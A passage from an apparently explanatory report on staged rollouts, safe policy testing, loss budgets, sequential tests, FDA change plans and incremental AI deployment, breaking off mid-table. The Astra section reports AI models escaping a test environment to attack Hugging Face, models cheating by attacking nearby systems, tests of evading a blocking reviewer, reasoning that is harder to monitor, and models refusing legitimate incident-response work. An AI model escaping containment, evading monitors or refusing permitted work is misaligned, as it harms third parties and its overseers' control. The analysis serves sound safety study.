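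3. Search the training set for a candidate and test it on the test set.
4. If the candidate passes and its estimated value is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list.

In their experiments, the threshold for passing stayed at the initial policy's estimated performance throughout.

On mountain car with the approximate bounds, a single batch of 200 episodes from the initial policy led to an average return of about 0.6. Daedalus ran the same number of episodes in cycles of 50 and reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to each new policy spending more time in good regions, so that its log gives tighter bounds for even better policies.

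The version Thomas and colleagues tested keeps its old test data after a policy passes. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because those data influenced which policy ran next and hence which candidates the search would find. Discarding them would avoid the problem but leave each later test with only the latest episodes. Thomas and colleagues judged the larger test set worth the small error.

The desk could use the same approach for C. With a tolerance of 0.01, the original log allows a candidate that sends 3.6% of tickets to C. The next 10,000 tickets would then include about 370 C tickets, enough to give "always C" a bound of about 0.72. The desk would need 20,000 tickets in all, instead of the roughly 60,000 it would need if it waited for the baseline to log enough C tickets.

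Daedalus can also stall as the desk did earlier, when it adopted "always B" and stopped collecting data on C. In the mountain car experiments, every policy gave each action some probability, so each log had at least a little data on the alternatives. An operator whose policies don't do this has to reserve a random share of cases for untried actions.

New data also help less if the analyst gives them the wrong weights. In the advertising simulation, a million episodes from the new policy raised its bound only from 0.0803 to about 0.081. Thomas and colleagues weighted each episode by the policy that had produced it, so the five million older episodes kept their large weights and most of their noise. The million new episodes alone would give a bound of about 0.085 if clicks are roughly independent. Weighting all six million episodes by the mixture of the two policies would cap every weight at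 6.

### What the operator widens

Two small rollouts with the same number of D decisions can produce very different evidence. Suppose 10,000 customers each need 20 decisions. The desk could use D for every decision for 100 customers, or it could use D with a 1% chance at each decision for all customers. Either way, the log has about 2,000 D decisions.

| What starts small | What the log covers | What it leaves out |
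|---|---|---|
| Share of cases: D handles 1% of customers throughout | Complete episodes under "always D" | Effects that appear only at scale |
| Size of the change: D has a 1% chance at every decision | What happens when D replaces a single decision | Long runs of D |
| Permitted actions: D may reset passwords but not issue refunds | Password resets by D | Refunds by D |

If D gets 1% of cases, the effective sample size for "always D" is about 100 episodes. A problem such as a long queue on D's phone line would not show up until D handled many more customers.

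With a 1% chance at each decision, about 18% of customers meet D at least once, but fewer than 2% meet it more than once. The chance that D handles all 20 decisions is one in 10⁴⁰, so the log cannot be used to evaluate "always D" by weighting whole episodes. The log is much more useful for evaluating a policy that gives D a 2% chance. As shown earlier, making small changes at every decision made a strict test on old data easier to pass, but assigning whole customers to the candidate did not. Assigning whole customers is still the better way to collect new data on a candidate that differs greatly from the baseline.

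Restricting permissions limits the kind of harm D can do, but the log then has no data on actions that are still forbidden. Even after ten thousand successful password resets, the success rate of D's refunds could be anywhere between 0 and 1, unless the operator assumes that the two tasks are related. To extend D's permissions to refunds, the operator must either make that assumption or tolerate a first trial without it.

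A rollout can combine these methods, for example by letting D issue refunds for 1% of customers. A ramp schedule with stopping rules then sets how quickly each limit rises.

### Errors and losses over many rounds

The chances of error add up over a series of tests, as they do when testing many candidates on one log. After k rounds, the total error rate can be as high as kδ. (Thomas and colleagues print this limit as 2δ, apparently a slip, since that is the limit for two rounds.) With δ = 0.05, the total over ten rounds can reach 50%, or about 40% if every candidate is bad and the tests are independent. Bonferroni's correction would keep the total over ten rounds to 5%, but it makes the normal bound's allowance 57% larger.

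Tolerated losses can also add up. If each policy may be 0.01 worse than the one it replaces, ten rounds can lower the desk's value from 0.61 to 0.51 without any errors. Comparing every candidate with the original baseline keeps the total permitted loss at 0.01 regardless of the number of rounds, although the chances of error still accumulate.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies gradual decline in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. Drug regulators call such decline *bio-creep*. In the paper's simulations, a new model could be up to 5 percentage points worse on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) if it was better on the other.

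One simulated manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Two such updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each model only with the last approved one consistently let performance decline.

Keeping the original model as the reference did badly in a different simulation, where the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. By then the current model was so far above the original that a much worse replacement could still pass. The rule behaved almost like one that approves everything, and it had the worst error rate and the worst average performance of the rules tested. The support desk would have the same problem after adopting D. A gate that still used the original threshold of 0.6101 would let the desk replace D, which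 solves 95% of tickets, with B, which solves 70%. Daedalus makes this less likely by also requiring a new policy to have a higher estimated value than the earlier ones, but that comparison has no guarantee.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new model with every model approved so far and giving the whole series an error budget. Each set of tests uses part of the budget, and that part is restored after a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, the tests would eventually become too strict to approve anything. A second version also restores some of the budget when a model proves better than the previous benchmark. In the simulations, both versions controlled bio-creep without losing much ability to approve real improvements. However, Feng and colleagues could run every model on the same patients, so coverage was not a problem.

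### Improvements that small steps cannot reach

Sometimes every small change toward a better policy makes things worse. Suppose a ticket needs a diagnosis and then a repair, and the desk has a new procedure for each. The old pair solves 61% of tickets and the new pair solves 90%, but an old procedure combined with a new one solves only 20%. If the desk uses each new procedure independently with probability p, its success rate is

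0.61 − 0.82 × p + 1.11 × p².

This value is 0.54 at p = 10%, falls to 0.46 at p = 37%, and does not return to 0.61 until p is about 74%. A gate that tests one small increase in p at a time would need a tolerance of about 0.15 to let the desk raise p that far.

Expanding the rollout by share of cases avoids the dip. If the desk uses both new procedures on a random 1% of tickets and neither on the rest, its success rate rises to 0.613. The average success rate changes linearly with the share of tickets, so if the new pair is better, any share improves on using neither.

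*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of learning to control a machine while keeping the expected cost of every episode below a limit. The method starts with at least one policy that is safe under every model of the machine that the operator considers plausible. It draws many such models at random and allows a policy only if its predicted cost stays below the limit, with a margin, in all of them. From the allowed policies that would provide enough new information, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Each episode reduces uncertainty about the machine, which can allow more policies. The method stops when no allowed policy would provide enough new information.

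They prove that, under their assumptions and with high probability, every episode meets the limit and the final policy is nearly as good as the best one in a certain set. That set contains only policies that can be reached from a starting policy through a continuous path of safe policies. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the operator starts with a policy that passes on the left. Gradually changing that policy into one that passes on the right would at some point steer the car into the obstacle. The right-hand route may be safe and faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that the method will find it.

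The theorem also does not rule this out, since data from the left might make the models accurate enough to certify the right-hand route directly. A smaller safety margin can also connect regions that a larger one separates.

A random rollout could reach the right-hand route without any intermediate policies. Vignola and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and they apply the cost limit to each one. If the limit applied instead to the average over all episodes, the operator could use an unproven route in a small share of them. The average cost would stay low even if the route were dangerous, but each car sent that way would face the full risk of a crash.

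## How fast to widen a rollout

A *ramp schedule* sets what share of cases a candidate policy gets at each stage of a rollout and how long each stage lasts. A slow schedule limits how many people a bad policy can affect, but it also keeps most people on the old policy for longer when the new one is good.

Suppose the support desk handles 1,000 tickets a day and gives D 1%, 5%, 20% and then 50% of them before switching completely. D solves 95% of tickets and the baseline solves 61%, so with a week per stage, the desk would solve about 7,700 fewer tickets than if it switched immediately. With a day per stage, it would solve about 1,100 fewer. If D solved no tickets, the desk would solve about 43 fewer in a week at 1% than with the baseline alone, and D's ten failures on the first day would be enough to end the trial.

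Small faults take longer to find. If D solved 58% of tickets, the desk would need to give it about 1,650 tickets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 165 days if D got 1% of tickets and just over three days if it got 50%.

### What slow ramps cost

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, measured the delay at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. The average experiment went through four ramps of about six days each, or almost a month. Staff chose their own steps, and in 2015 they used more than 300 sequences. They waited about as long at 5% as at 50%, although a day at 50% gives roughly five times as much information because the comparison is most precise when the two groups are equal.

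Xu and her co-authors argue that waiting at a small share can do more harm than widening sooner. Suppose a change lowers revenue by 1%. Running it at a 10% share for two weeks loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full scale, and in their example that is still too little data to detect the loss. Running it at 50% for two days loses as much as one day at full scale and provides enough data to detect the loss. This result probably depends on the same people returning to the site, since Xu and her co-authors found that running an experiment for more than a week added little precision. If every day brought new cases, as at the support desk, two weeks at 10% would give about 2.5 times as much information as two days at 50%.

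Researchers replayed 484 past experiments with an algorithm that widened each one as soon as the risk looked tolerable. It stopped 29% of them and brought the rest to a 50% share in a median of 12 days, about half the time the original rollouts took. After one day at 5%, it would have widened 58% of the experiments, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions. But all 484 had originally spent at least a week at 50%, so the sample excluded any experiment that staff had stopped earlier for doing harm.

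Early stages can also improve the product. Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, note that most LinkedIn teams used the first stage to fix faults and then measured the improved version at a 50% rollout. They estimate that, over seven months of experiments, releasing in stages increased the improvement in one of the firm's main metrics by 20%. Their estimate assumes that a change would have had the same effect at either stage.

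### A loss budget for the whole rollout

In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), the operator sets a loss budget for the whole rollout and a small probability δ of exhausting it. In a deployment gate, δ is instead the chance of admitting a bad policy. The loss is what the candidate's cases would have earned under the baseline minus what they actually earned. At each stage, the method gives the candidate as many cases as the budget allows, up to half.

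The operator first divides δ among the stages. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on be the permitted chance of exhausting the budget at each stage, provided that it has lasted until then. The chance that the budget survives all T stages is at least

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T),

so this product must be at least 1 − δ. With δ = 5% and five equal stages, each Δ is 1.02%. Simply dividing 5% by five would give 1%, so the product rule gains very little here.

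To find the size of the next stage, suppose D has handled M tickets so far and solved S of them. Let v be D's estimated success rate and V₀ the baseline's. If D gets another m tickets, the expected total loss is

loss(m) = M × V₀ − S + m × (V₀ − v).

The first two terms estimate the loss so far. The desk can't observe this loss directly, because it never sees what the baseline would have done with D's tickets. The last term predicts the loss in the next stage. The variance of the total is

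σ(m)² = m² × s² + m × σ_D² + (m + M) × σ₀²,

where s is the standard error of v, and σ_D² and σ₀² are the variances of a single ticket's result under D and under the baseline. The next stage can have as many tickets as satisfy

loss(m) + z × σ(m) ≤ budget,

where a normal variable has a probability of Δ of being more than z standard deviations above its mean. (The full formula also allows for uncertainty about V₀.)

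Suppose the budget is 61 solved tickets, Δ is 1.02% and the first stage gave D 50 tickets, of which it solved 30. D then looks about as good as the baseline, and the next stage can have 307 tickets. The expected loss is only 3.6 tickets, but σ is 24.7 and z is 2.32, so the left side comes to 60.9. Almost the whole budget covers uncertainty about D. The table shows how the next stage depends on the first if the desk expects another 10,000 tickets.

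| Tickets D solved in the first stage | D tickets allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 59 |
| 30 of 50 | 307 |
| 47 of 50 | 5,000 (the maximum) |

If D failed 40 of 50 tickets, the method would still give it another 59, because it always uses as much of the budget as the risk limit allows. An operator who wants to stop a bad policy sooner needs a separate stopping rule.

Li and his co-authors simulated 5,000 rollouts of ten stages, with 500 users per stage and a loss budget of 500. The new version lowered each user's outcome by 1 on average. (The paper gives this effect as +1 in places, apparently by mistake.) The loss exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of rollouts, below the permitted 5%, and the rate was similar for four different kinds of outcome data. The limit failed when the new version got worse at every stage, because the method predicts each stage's loss from earlier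 results.

The operator can also hold back part of the budget. In another simulation, the new version was harmful at first and improved from stage to stage. Limiting the loss to 400 during the first five stages led to a faster rollout, because more of the budget was left when the version became good.

They also applied the method to summary data from a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a formal budget, but it roughly matched one the method produced with part of the budget held back. The new version's average result was at least as good as the old one's at every stage, so this comparison provides little evidence about protection from harm.

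### Checking the results every hour

An operator who checks a rollout every hour can stop a bad version early, but ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look. If the new version is identical to the old one, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with a hundred it is about 37%. Repeated checks also raise the chance that a bad version passes by luck if the operator widens the rollout as soon as a test shows the risk to be acceptable.

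A *sequential test* keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often the operator looks. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system at Uber that uses one. Its interval for the difference between the two versions is

estimated difference ± √[(V × (V + τ) / τ) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V))],

where V is the variance of the estimated difference, α is the permitted error rate and τ is a constant. At α = 0.05, this interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 for a single look. The operator therefore needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision, in return for being able to stop at any time.

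The basic test also assumes that observations are independent, but one user can produce many sessions. In a week of hourly tests on Uber's data, treating those sessions as independent caused too many false alarms. Zhao and his co-authors corrected the variance by recalculating the results with one group of users left out at a time, which kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

If the test detects a decline, the system can switch the feature off for everyone. Otherwise, one of three rules sets the next share:

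- The time-based rule follows a fixed schedule, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.
- The power-based rule calculates how many users the test needs to detect the smallest decline the developer cares about. If the observed difference is larger than that, fewer users are enough.
- The risk-based rule limits the probability that the total loss will exceed an amount C.

With a permitted probability of 10%, the risk-based rule allows a total number of exposed users of

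C / (1.28 × SE − G),

where G is the estimated gain per user and SE its uncertainty, both of which combine the data with a prior. This has the same form as the earlier formula for the share that a gate admits under a tolerance. The next stage can have this number minus the users already exposed.

Zhao and his co-authors tested the rules on simulated data and on data from a real rollout, with 200 runs per setting. They created faulty versions by raising a yes-or-no metric by about 5% and treating the rise as harmful. The system tested every hour and widened the rollout once a day. It switched fully to the new version once it had enough data for a 90% chance of detecting a 5% change. In each cell of the table, the first number is for simulated data and the second is for real data.

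| Rule | Hours to detect a fault | Sample before detection | Hours to full rollout, no fault | Sample before full rollout | Faulty runs with loss above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 63 / 58 | 12,085 / 11,126 | 61 / 67 | 9,591 / 13,281 | 5% / 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 55 / 52 | 11,803 / 10,981 | 57 / 63 | 10,186 / 13,104 | 9% / 22% |
| Power-based | 57 / 54 | 11,528 / 9,282 | 52 / 60 | 9,876 / 13,420 | 7% / 14% |
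| Risk-based | 52 / 44 | 11,857 / 9,438 | 47 / 52 | 9,300 / 12,420 | 10% / 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest at both finding faults and releasing good versions. Its target was a 10% chance of exceeding the loss limit, and the actual rates of about 10% and 12% were within the error expected from 200 runs. The fast fixed schedule exceeded the limit in 9% of simulated runs but 22% of real-data runs. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to losses, so its risk depends on the data. Zhao and his co-authors still suggest that operators start with one, because it is simple and safe enough for most business uses.

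More recent work applies sequential tests to other systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that propose changes to themselves. It requires sequential tests or fixed operational limits for repeated monitoring and bases the size and length of the first stage on the kind of change, treating new wording as low risk and new permissions as high risk. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers machine-learning models that an operator retrains because conditions have changed. A sequential test alone does not make the comparison reliable in this case, because conditions may still be changing during the trial and the retraining data may be corrupted.

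### When a lack of evidence counts as a pass

A deployment gate keeps the baseline when it has too little evidence, but many rollout systems widen the rollout instead. LinkedIn's algorithm accepted up to a 20% chance of widening an experiment whose risk was above the limit, but only a 1% chance of holding back an experiment whose risk was acceptable. If it reached no conclusion within seven days, it recommended widening. Xu and her co-authors were comfortable with this because LinkedIn could identify bad experiments quickly.

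*ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes a rollout controller for robots and other embodied agents that applies this default even when a new version received no traffic during the trial. One of its software tests checks that the controller promotes such a version. Uber's requirement of a 90% chance of detecting a 5% change prevents this, because a version with no users cannot meet it.

False alarms are one reason for lenient defaults. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checks that every code and configuration change at Meta must pass. Each false alarm pauses or reverses a release and delays those queued behind it, and engineers learn to ignore checks that often raise them. Meta reduced the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test a check on 30 days of past data before using it. Engineers can also turn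 off checks for the smallest stages, where there is too little data to judge. When they do, getting through that stage provides no evidence about the metrics those checks cover.

### What small stages miss

Some results arrive too late to be seen in a short stage. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) simulates a new version that brings in rewards much sooner than the old one, but the rewards are about 40% smaller and more users never produce any. The new version is ahead at first and behind later, so an operator who widened the rollout on early results would spread the worse version. Lindon and Kallus's method gives a valid interval at any time for the difference in total reward so far. It does not predict the final difference, and they suggest that operators may often need to keep watching until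 every user has been in the experiment for a set period.

Software that fails to release memory causes a similar delay, because some devices crash within minutes and others only after hours. In a real trial with half the devices on each version, Lindon and Kallus's method detected extra crashes almost immediately. Severe faults like this are the easiest to catch. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) reports another case, in which its sequential test almost immediately detected a rise in support calls after a streaming app update caused playback to crash.

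The first users may also differ from later ones, even when the operator picks them at random. Xu and her co-authors point out that a one-day experiment mostly reflects heavy users, who are the most likely to visit on any given day. People's reactions to a redesign can also fade as they get used to it. Xu and her co-authors recommend holding the rollout at 50% for at least a week and, if reactions may change, keeping a small group on the old version for more than a month. Averages can also hide problems. Mao and Bojinov describe a new bidding system for advertisers that improved LinkedIn's main metrics in its first stage but reduced revenue from campaigns with small target audiences. The team found this only through further analysis and fixed it before the full release.

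Other effects depend on scale. If D's phone queue gets longer as D receives more tickets, D gets worse at every stage. The loss budget failed under this pattern in simulations by Li and his co-authors. LinkedIn sometimes added a stage at about 75% to check that its servers could handle the load. A change can also harm services that its own team does not monitor, so Meta automatically runs the checks for closely connected services.

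Rare harms are the hardest to find at a small share. If a harm has probability p per use, the chance of seeing none in m uses is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/m. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, the operator needs about 300,000 uses without seeing it. At a 1% share, that takes 30 million tickets, or about 82 years at the support desk's 1,000 a day, compared with 600 days at a 50% share.

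A larger share shortens the wait but exposes the same number of people. If the harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, those 300,000 uses would cause three cases on average.

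## Incremental deployment as a safety doctrine and its competitive costs

Some AI developers accept limited harm from early releases because they expect those releases to prevent greater harm later. They argue that powerful systems should reach the public in small steps, so that everyone can learn from each step before the next. OpenAI has followed versions of this doctrine since 2019. Its releases have differed in what the company expanded at each step and in how much people could learn from one step about the next.

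### GPT-2: one model size at a time

An early statement of the idea is OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2, a model that generates text by predicting the next word. OpenAI released only a small version that February and withheld the full one for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

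*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces that phrase to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. GPT-2 had no comparable fix, so the delay mainly gave people time to study the model and prepare for it.

In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed its approach to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. (OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

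| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its text almost as credible as real news |
| November | 1.5 billion | Slightly more credible text than in August; no strong evidence of misuse |

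OpenAI set no numerical criteria for these steps. In May, it listed factors it had considered, such as how easily people could generate coherent text, how soon others might publish a similar model and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It didn't say what level of any factor would make it stop. In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest version within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. As in many software rollouts, the default was therefore to release if no evidence against it emerged.

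The evidence for the last step came partly from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. People gave text from the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI took the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. Measured from the version released in May, the rise was 0.84, more than four times as large. The survey compared each version with the one before, as did the approval rule that let diagnostic software get worse in simulations by Feng and colleagues. The comparison was better justified in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI could not recall the 774-million-parameter version, so the extra harm from the full model depended on what that model added.

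Progress on detecting GPT-2's text also fell short of what OpenAI had considered necessary. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing and screened a million articles, 10,000 of them generated by the model, it would catch 9,500 of those but also flag 49,500 articles by people. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and released the full model partly to help others study detection.

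The finding of no strong evidence of misuse is hard to interpret because anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could run it privately, so OpenAI had no log of what most users did with it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log its use and withdraw it, but only as long as no copy leaves those servers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

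### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI extended the argument in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Its central claim is that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because people and institutions can adapt while the stakes are still fairly low. Deploying weaker systems first also reduces how often society has only one chance to get something right. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the practical point that people can prepare better for technical and political problems when they have concrete AI systems to think about.

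In the 2023 statement, OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits. The downsides it named included help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. It did not specify how anyone would measure these effects or how large they would have to be.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, the systems before it are useful mainly for practicing caution, and OpenAI gives its handling of GPT-2 as an example. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can make each system safer by learning from the one before. OpenAI now takes the second view, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

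Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI's 2019 statements support him. In May of that year, the company said its staged release was meant to give people time to study the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release, which is already iterative deployment. Brundage also argued, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the new account favors releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is about the burden of proof, since a developer can release in small steps and still require evidence of safety before each one.

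The second view depends on how much the record of one system reveals about the next. The support desk's 1% rollout of D produced data on D itself, but applying data from the small version of GPT-2 to the full model required assuming that the two were alike in the relevant ways. OpenAI partly accepts this point, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

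### GPT-6 Astra: one group of users at a time

OpenAI took the trusted-user approach with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, other OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed Astra. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

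OpenAI expanded general access to GPT‑6 Astra separately from access to its advanced cybersecurity features. The model, with safeguards against hacking, went first to selected organizations and then, a matter of days later according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, to paying subscribers. The advanced features went to a small group of testers that included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI planned to widen access to these features through Daybreak, its program for security professionals.

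The evidence for the release came from tests before launch:

- On attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the July incident, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.
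- In another test, an automatic reviewer had just blocked one of the model's actions. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

These are large improvements, but the first result still leaves 8.5% of the requests unrefused. Astra's true rate of cheating could also be above zero, even though the simulation recorded no cases. If the simulation had consisted of 100 independent tests, for example, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 3%. OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and can stop unauthorized actions, but Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* notes that researchers had found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

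OpenAI said it would widen access to the cybersecurity features once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse, as Forlini reported. It gave no figure that would show whether Astra had met this condition. Ordinary subscribers also got Astra only days after the first organizations did, which left little time to learn from the first group, so the case for general release rested mostly on the tests before launch.

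The choice of testers limits what OpenAI can learn from the first stage. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to block some legitimate work, and security professionals will quickly discover where that happens. But a group chosen for its trustworthiness contains few attackers, so its logs include little data on how well the safeguards stop them. Tests by people paid to imitate attackers can supply some of the missing data if they use the methods real attackers would use.

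What a model will do also depends on the user's access group. An earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests in an internal evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% for members of Daybreak Blue, the program's less permissive tier. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations among the conditions for access. On that evaluation, giving someone GPT-5.6-Cyber was a far larger step than admitting them to Daybreak Blue, which raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point.

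In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialized version of Astra, trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. OpenAI invited security teams to apply through Daybreak.

### How a regulator approves changes in advance

Under US rules for medical software, a developer and a regulator can agree on the criteria for a change in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

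In guidance for AI-enabled devices that it finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify it.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and delivering the update, with performance criteria for the tests.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

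Suppose a company sells software that finds tumors in images from two makes of scanner, and its plan allows it to add a third. The protocol requires the software to detect at least 90% of tumors in a separate set of images from the new scanner. The company can release the update if the software detects 93% and meets the plan's other criteria, but not if it detects 88%. The changed device must keep its intended use, so diagnosing a different disease would fall outside the plan, and the company would have to apply again.

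The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can accumulate. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device's maker must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan.

OpenAI's releases had stages but no criteria of this kind. The seven factors for GPT-2 and "the right calibration" for Astra let the company decide afterwards what would count as enough evidence. The medical approach would be difficult to copy in full, because a maker of tumor software can specify its next change and test it on stored images, while a developer of general-purpose models often does not know what a new model will be able to do until after training it. Such a developer could still commit in advance to criteria for smaller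 decisions, such as the rate of blocked attacks required before another thousand users get Astra's cybersecurity features.

### What caution costs a developer

A developer that delays a release loses sales, and OpenAI had much to lose by delaying Astra. According to Forlini, OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue, and its safeguards delayed the model by several weeks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals'.

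Customers also put pressure on OpenAI to shorten the stages. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan were used to getting new models on the first day, and they flooded OpenAI employees' posts with complaints when Astra went to selected organizations first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the "messy" rollout. The Italian site TuttoTech reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI also promised paying users a reset of their usage limits for each day they waited. Free Press Journal later reported that all paying customers had access. Each day of delay thus had an immediate and visible drawback, while the benefit of another day of testing was uncertain and would have been hard for customers to see.

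Strict safeguards can also send users to competitors. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July attack, the models refused. Hugging Face then turned to an open-source Chinese model, as Forlini reports. The refusals did not prevent the work, and Anthropic lost the chance to learn how its models performed in a real emergency.

A small release also produces data slowly. At 10,000 uses a day, a developer needs a month to collect the 300,000 uses that can rule out a 1-in-100,000 harm, compared with about seven hours at a million uses a day. The cautious developer could learn from a faster rival's incidents if the rival published them. Every developer therefore has a reason to let another release first, and whichever does so has a reason to keep its results private.

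Incremental deployment also hinders people outside the company. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes a doctor at Imperial College London who, once GPT-2 was out, adapted it in only 24 hours to write scientific abstracts. The doctor could have done this much earlier if OpenAI had released the full model initially. The report also notes that independent researchers find it harder to evaluate a model they cannot fully use. A developer that restricts access to gain time for research therefore also reduces the number of people who can do that research.

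### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a simple model of how much safety competing developers would give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

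A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. If one team raises its level by a small amount x, there are two effects. It wins with a probability of about 1/n, and in those cases it is now x safer, which adds x/n to its average payoff. But it also becomes less likely to win, by about x/μ. Each race it loses in this way replaces a payoff of s with one of (1 − e) × s, a loss of e × s. No team wants to change its choice when the two effects are equal:

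1/n = e × s / μ, which gives s = μ / (n × e).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More rivals and greater enmity make the teams less careful. They become more careful when μ is large, because the winner then depends more on differences in capability and less on who skips precautions.

Now suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It gains by doing this if s − Δ exceeds (1 − e) × s, its payoff if the leader wins. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep s at or below Δ/e, so a smaller lead allows less safety.

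The table gives the average risk of disaster with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
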